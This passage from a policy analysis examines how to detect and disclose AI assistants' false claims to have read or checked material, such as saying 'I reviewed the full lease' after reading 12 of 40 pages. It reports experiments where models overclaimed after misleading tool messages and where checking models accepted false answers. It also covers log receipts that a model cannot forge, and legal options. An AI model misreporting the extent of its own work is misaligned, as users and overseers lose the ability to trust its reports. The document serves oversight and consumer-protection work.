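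Deciding which sentences claim a check is harder than looking up an event. To help with this, Basu instructs the model to label each claim with its source and the record that supports it. Claude did so in about 92% of responses, GPT-4 in 88% and open-weight models in 85%. The system treats unlabelled responses as unsupported.

### True claims lost and false claims missed

Suppose the software spots 90% of verification claims, whether true or false. Of the claims it spots, it correctly rejects 90% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones, perhaps because the log uses a different name for the same file. These rates are invented. The table applies them to 1,000 answers, each with at most one claim, first where false claims are common and then where they are rare.

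| Per 1,000 answers | False claims common | False claims rare |
|---|---|---|
| True claims in the drafts | 800 | 890 |
| False claims in the drafts | 100 | 10 |
| True claims wrongly removed or narrowed | 36 | 40 |
| False claims removed or narrowed | 81 | 8 |
| False claims that survive | 19 | 2 |

The procedure is a clear improvement where false claims are common, but where they are rare it rejects five true claims for every false one it catches. Overclaiming is probably much rarer for a single lease than for a large collection of files, so the second column may be closer to the tenant's situation. The deployer could limit the damage by replacing a rejected sentence with the list of pages from the log instead of deleting it. If the sentence was true, the tenant would still learn what the assistant had read.

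If half of the 100 false claims were implied, and the software spotted only half of those, 37 would remain instead of 19. Users might also trust the remaining claims more if the app advertised that it checks its assistant's claims.

Basu reports better figures from a test on 1,800 simulated responses, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The system caught 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. The 91% figure looks slightly high, because the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. The errors were also clear-cut, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", and none of the six types was a false claim to have read all of something. The test therefore offers little guidance on Answer A.

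### Saying how much the assistant read

A coverage statement removes the need to find claims in the answer. Without input from the model, the deployer's software counts the pages in the uploaded file and the pages it sent to the model, then displays "Read 12 of 40 pages (1 to 12)" next to the answer. The statement helps as much with Answer B as with Answer A, because the tenant can see which pages the model received whatever the answer implies.

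The rule would have to define "read". In their file-review experiment, Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if a single line unique to it reached the model, which is far too generous a standard for consumer disclosures. A page should count as read only if its whole text reached the model. A scanned page that produced no text should count as unread, and a keyword search should have its own wording, such as "searched 40 pages for 'fee'". Some tasks, such as looking up train fares, have no sensible total to report, so the assistant can only list the web pages it opened.

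Deployers might prefer to show the page count only when the assistant has not read every page, because users who see "40 of 40" every day will stop noticing it. But the absence of a count would then imply that every page was read, so a software fault that hid the count would mislead people. A reasonable compromise would be to show a small count on every answer about a document and a larger one when the reading was incomplete.

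A deployer could game the rule by sending every page to the model, even if the model uses them poorly. For a lease, that would still be an improvement, because the model would at least have page 31. For large jobs, it could be expensive. In Sánchez's experiment, burying the relevant documents among others raised GPT-5.6-sol's cost per correct answer from about 6 cents to 37 cents. The disclosure line itself costs almost nothing, and a deployer that can't afford a full reading could still sell a partial one with an accurate label.

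### Logs that users can open, and signed receipts

Few users would open a log. People rarely inspected the citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment, and they would be even less likely to open a log than a link. A log would be more useful after something had gone wrong. A tenant who unexpectedly owed a fee could see that the assistant had stopped reading at page 12. A journalist or researcher could also compare many logs with the corresponding answers.

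A tenant may see her own lease, but a letting agent's assistant might have opened other tenants' files during the same task. Her copy of the assistant's log would have to leave those files out. Deployers will also want to withhold their instructions to the model. A list of document names and page numbers would be more useful to most users than the raw log, which is full of code.

A log can be trusted only as much as those who can edit it. In Basu's design, the program that runs a tool also issues a receipt recording the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a hash of the input and output. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. The program signs the receipt with a secret key that the model has no access to, so the model can't forge a receipt for a call that never ran.

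That protects the deployer from its model, but the tenant still has to trust the deployer, which holds the key and could sign a false receipt. Basu's signatures also use HMAC, in which the same key makes and checks a signature. Anyone able to check a receipt could therefore forge one, so in court the receipts would be little better evidence than an ordinary log. A deployer could instead use a public-key signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can make, and immediately deposit each receipt with an outsider. It could then no longer rewrite the record after a complaint, though it could still have recorded something false at the start.

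Zero-knowledge proofs, a more elaborate alternative, can establish mathematically that a particular model produced an answer. But Basu notes that they take minutes per answer and that a model can run exactly as intended and still write something false. Proof that Claude wrote "I reviewed the full lease" would not help a tenant find out whether it had done so.

### What a log cannot show

A log can establish that a given page reached the model, but not that the model understood it. Sánchez makes the same point about receipts, which show what an answer rests on but not why the model gave it. An agent may never find the evidence, may find it without the relevant passage reaching its usable input, or may receive the passage and misread it. A good log can help reveal the first two failures, but a misreading can look the same in the log as a competent reading.

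An accurate coverage statement could still mislead. A tenant who sees "Read 40 of 40 pages" might infer that the assistant assessed every clause, much as buyers might have inferred from General Motors' 172-point inspection that somebody had dealt with the recalls. "Sent 40 of 40 pages to the AI" is less natural but more accurate. A regulator should compare the two in a copy test before prescribing the wording.

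### When the tool's own message is misleading

A log can also be wrong about what a tool did. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied this problem in a research assistant for the archive of the Pilsudski Institute in New York. A tool's formatter is the code that turns its internal result into the text a model reads. Jeffries calls a formatter "warped" if the tool worked but the text misrepresents the result.

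One search tool returned at most 20 documents. Its message for the year 1920 began "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772 for that year. Another tool displayed the message "Searched the FULL text" after examining only the first million characters. In one case, the search term first appeared 72 characters past that limit. A model that relied on either message could falsely claim that its search was complete without contradicting anything in its log.

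In October 2026 Jeffries reported an experiment with 40 such cases. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every case five times with the warped message and five times with a clear one, for a total of 1,200 runs. The table shows the share of answers that contained an unsupported claim, for the 32 cases Jeffries had not used to refine the grading.

| What the warped message got wrong or left out | Warped message | Clear message |
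|---|---|---|
| How much text the tool searched | 100% | 8% |
| How many results there were in total | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

Models that checked the answers did no better. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers about the first three kinds of problem and had three models judge whether the tool's output supported each one. The models accepted the false answers all 90 times with the warped messages, but rejected them all 90 times when the messages were clear and everything else was the same.

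In another test, on 46 false answers the agents had written themselves, the checking models reliably caught the errors only when they had the missing facts and were asked whether the answer was correct. Asking that question without providing the facts made no difference. When the models had the facts but were asked only whether the tool's output supported the answer, they still accepted 61% of the false answers.

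The claim-matching procedure has the same weakness. If a document reader sent only the first 12 pages of the lease with the message "Lease loaded in full", software that trusted the message would approve Answer A. The deployer should therefore take the page count from the uploaded file, which has 40 pages. Jeffries recommends that tools report what they searched, including any limit, and whether they cut the list of results. They should also mark each value as estimated or confirmed and label every identifier with its numbering system. Labeling identifiers barely helped in the experiment, so Jeffries suggests having software reject the wrong kind.

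These percentages don't measure how often formatters mislead in practice, because Jeffries chose cases from known faults in one system. The clear messages also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the facts alone might have had a smaller effect. But an audit with ordinary coding agents also found warped formatters in OpenClaw and Hermes, two popular open-source agent systems, and OpenClaw's maintainers have accepted a fix.

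### The duties compared

| Duty | Cost and delay | Privacy | How a company could game it | Demands on the user | Small companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match claims to the log | Low; milliseconds, or seconds if a second model reads each answer | Uses data the deployer already has | Train the assistant to imply checks instead of stating them | None | Manageable with shared software |
| Coverage statement | Very low; no noticeable delay | Reveals only page counts | Send every page, whatever use the model makes of it | One line | Easy for documents |
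| Log the user can open | Moderate; mostly design work | May expose other people's files | Bury the log or fill it with code | High; few will look | Moderate |
| Signed receipts | Low computing cost, but someone must manage the keys | Hashes reveal little, but extracted facts may not | Sign a false record | None, unless someone checks them | Hard without ready-made tools |
| Keep logs for regulators | Storage and security; no delay to answers | The greatest risk of the six | Record very little to begin with | None | Heavy |
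| Publish overclaim rates | High; repeated testing | Low if the tests use invented documents | Choose easy tests | Few will read them | Very hard without a shared test |

The privacy risk of keeping logs depends on what they contain. A deployer that stored every lease and medical bill for six months would attract thieves. It would usually need to keep only the page numbers, a hash of the file and the sentences in the answer that reported a check, and it would delete the rest. If a dispute arose, a tenant could supply her lease and the deployer could use the hash to confirm that it was the same file.

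Published rates are hard to compare. OpenAI's own figures and its models' results in OverclaimBench differ more than a hundredfold. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation don't think benchmarks in general are reliable enough yet for mandatory disclosure. They think benchmarks are better used as evidence for claims that developers already choose to make. Only a developer that advertised its assistant as honest about its work would then have to produce a test of that honesty.

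### Three ways a disclosure rule can fail

Laws that require developers to describe their training data show how disclosure obligations can fall short. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in these laws, each a gap between what a rule requires and what it is supposed to achieve. The paper compares the laws to nutrition labels, which look simple but have proved hard to enforce.

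The specification gap arises when the required information doesn't serve the rule's purpose. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to state whether their training data includes personal information, but a person can't learn from that statement whether her own data is included. A checking rule could fail in the same way. If it required only a list of "sources consulted", the deployer could comply by writing "1 source: lease.pdf", and the tenant still wouldn't know whether the assistant had checked page 31. The rule therefore has to require the number of pages checked.

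The enforcement gap arises when nobody can tell whether a disclosure is true. It is severe for training data, because outsiders can't reliably determine what a finished model was trained on. Disclosures about what an assistant checked are much easier to test. A regulator could pose as a customer, upload a 40-page lease with an odd fact on page 31, and ask about that fact. If the app displayed "read 40 of 40 pages" but the assistant repeatedly missed the fact, the regulator would have a reason to demand the log. One miss would prove little, since the model might have received the page and overlooked the fact.

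Shen and colleagues call the third problem the impact gap, which arises when a company discloses everything the rule requires but neither companies nor the public behave differently. They cite the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that most people find the large amount of mandatory information neither understandable nor useful. This is the most serious doubt about checking disclosures, because there is little direct evidence on what a tenant would do after seeing that the assistant had read "12 of 40" pages. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment gives some reason for optimism, since showing people their chatbot's actual instructions halved its influence on them, while a general AI label had no effect. The tenant would also have an obvious next step, asking the assistant to read the other 28 pages, and a trial could measure how many people take it.

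### Compelled speech and the First Amendment

When an American government orders a company to publish information, it compels speech, and the company can challenge the order under the First Amendment. The outcome often depends on which of three tests the court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain them:

- Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what someone says. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
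- Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient. It allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures that reasonably relate to a substantial interest and aren't unduly burdensome.

The lawyer in *Zauderer* (1985) advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. A statement of what an AI assistant checked has much the same purpose, since it adds a fact without which the answer would be misleading.

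In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed the test. California had required crisis pregnancy centres to make disclosures about services including abortion, which the Court called "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies have since argued that many kinds of disclosures are controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings about glyphosate and acrylamide because scientists disagreed about the risk.

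Two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, suggest which disclosures courts might let a state require. In 2024 it blocked much of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate hate speech and misinformation. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's objection that the law made each company reveal "its policy opinion about contentious issues".

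On 9 November 2026 the same court ruled on California's climate disclosure laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. According to Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026), the state can, for now, require large companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It can't make them report emissions elsewhere in their supply chains or their climate-related financial risks. The majority reasoned that the permitted reports contain facts about a company's "own operations", while the law on financial risks demanded "subjective ideological assessments" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026).

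By that reasoning, disclosing "read 12 of 40 pages" should be comparatively safe. The page count already exists, it is a fact about the deployer's own service, and disclosing it doesn't require the deployer to take a position. The three digital rights groups draw a similar distinction in their attack on the FTC's accuracy proposal. They object to making a company announce that it puts some ideological aim ahead of accuracy, but think a law requiring developers to publish their system prompts might survive, partly because the prompts already exist.

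But the decision in *Sanchez* was split and preliminary, and the law is still changing. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block AB 2013, which xAI had challenged. He doubted that *Zauderer* applied, because the Supreme Court has used it only against misleading advertising, so he applied intermediate scrutiny instead. The Knight First Amendment Institute has urged the Ninth Circuit to apply a relaxed standard to laws that give the public accurate information about products. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

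A disclosure of what was checked has an advantage over AB 2013 because it is meant to prevent deception. Even a judge who confined *Zauderer* to misleading commercial speech might apply it to a disclosure that corrects a misleading report about a paid service. The company would reply that an assistant's answer isn't commercial speech and that the state is attaching its own words to protected expression. Legislators could weaken that reply by requiring the disclosure to appear in the app's interface, separate from the answer, and by limiting the duty to services that review documents for customers.

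The other duties are more open to legal challenge. A law that prescribed the claim-matching procedure would make companies suppress some true statements (36 per 1,000 answers in the first example), and courts are stricter about laws that suppress speech than about laws that require added facts. It would be safer to prohibit false verification claims and let each company decide how to avoid them. A duty to publish overclaim rates would require companies to classify their own answers as misleading under the government's definition. That takes more judgment than reporting a page count, particularly when an answer misleads only by what it leaves out.

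### Who would bear each duty, and under what kind of rule

The first three duties belong mainly with the deployer, which usually has the log and always controls what appears on screen. Whichever company runs the tool should issue the receipts and keep the log. That is normally the deployer, but it is Anthropic when a search runs on Anthropic's servers. Developers are better placed to measure overclaim rates for their models, because a small property website can't run thousands of tests. But a deployer that changes the instructions or cuts documents short can make a model overclaim when it otherwise wouldn't, so a large deployer should measure its own service as well.

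A statute could impose any of these duties on every company at once, with exemptions for small ones. It would also face the constitutional challenges just described, and legislators would have to define "read" for products that change every few months. An FTC policy statement would not be enough because, as the three groups point out, the FTC Act distinguishes such statements from binding rules that "define with specificity" which practices are unlawful.

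An FTC order binds one company after an investigation. It can be very detailed, and a company that consents to it would struggle to object to it as compelled speech. An order against a deployer whose assistant regularly produced Answer A could require coverage statements, log-keeping and yearly tests, but competitors could carry on as before.

A technical standard suits questions that lawyers are badly placed to answer, such as what counts as a page, what a receipt contains and how a tool reports that it truncated its results. Jeffries's four recommendations would be a good start. Companies can ignore a voluntary standard, but a statute or an order can refer to it, and engineers can revise it without waiting for a legislature.

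A **safe harbour** protects companies that take specified precautions. The FTC could promise not to pursue a deployer over occasional false reports if the deployer displayed coverage statements, compared express claims with the log and kept the evidence. In the first example above, the promise would cover the 19 false claims that the checks missed. A safe harbour would appeal to small companies, which could adopt shared software and know whether they were protected. It would also make companies less tempted to avoid measuring.

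Companies might buy the software, switch it on and stop paying attention. The FTC already approves industry safe-harbour programmes for children's online privacy, and TRUSTe, the company that skipped more than 1,000 of its annual reviews, ran one of them. Protection should therefore depend on results as well as on having the software, and should end if a deployer learns that its assistant is still making many false reports and does nothing about it.
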